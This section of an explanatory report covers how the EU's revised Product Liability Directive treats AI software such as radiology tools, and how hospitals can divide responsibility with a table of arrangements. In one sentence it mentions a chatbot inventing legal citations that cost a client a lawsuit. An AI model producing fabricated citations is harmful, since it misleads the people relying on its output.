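The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes it easier to hold makers liable. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under the 1985 rules. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was at fault. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Courts can also order the maker to disclose evidence.

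The maker remains fully liable to the patient even if a radiologist's mistake contributed to the injury. Otherwise, in joint work, the maker could point to the user's part in almost any error. But a missed bleed does not by itself prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect software to find every bleed. In the wrong-side example, a court would have to decide whether people are entitled to expect a system to warn its user that it has searched only half the skull.

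The directive covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss. A client who loses a lawsuit because a chatbot invented citations therefore cannot use the directive to sue the chatbot's maker. National law still governs negligence claims against radiologists and hospitals, because the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on such claims in 2025.

### Ways of dividing responsibility in advance

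A hospital can decide beforehand who answers for what instead of waiting for a court to rule. It can use one or more of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it settles | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision-maker | Who has to explain the decision | Whether she had the time, information and skill to make it well |
| Logs of who contributed what | What the system proposed and what she changed | Whether she thought about the parts she left alone |
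| Written authority to refuse or stop | That she was allowed to overrule the system | Who protects her if a reasonable refusal turns out to be wrong |
| Shared liability by contract | How the hospital and the maker divide the cost | Who was at fault |

Naming a decision-maker prevents everyone from blaming someone else, but a hospital that does nothing more may create a moral crumple zone. The hospital should also name the people who answer for decisions the radiologist does not make, such as the software's settings, its updates and the time she has for each scan.

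Logs can hurt the radiologist as well as help her. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently keep the AI's findings on the images. If the hospital keeps only those and the final report, the record will show that she disagreed with the AI but not why. Saving her first reading and a one-line reason for overruling the system would take time on every scan, but it would give her evidence that she took care, which the mock jurors seem to have valued. In joint work, the log also has to include her instructions to the system, or nobody can tell whether a bad search was her mistake or the system's.

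Article 14 of the AI Act will require that an overseer can disregard a high-risk system's output, but it does not protect her from the consequences of doing so. A hospital could promise in writing to defend any radiologist who overruled the software for a documented, reasonable cause. That would partly offset the incentive to agree with the AI, though it would not change how a jury sees the radiologist.

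A contract can commit the maker to pay part of any damages, which gives the maker a reason to fix recurring errors. The contract cannot reduce what the patient may claim, because the new directive does not let makers exclude their liability to an injured person by contract. Makers may insist on an exception for errors that follow from the user's instructions. In joint work that exception could cover a large share of errors, and the hospital and the maker would need the log to decide whether it applies.
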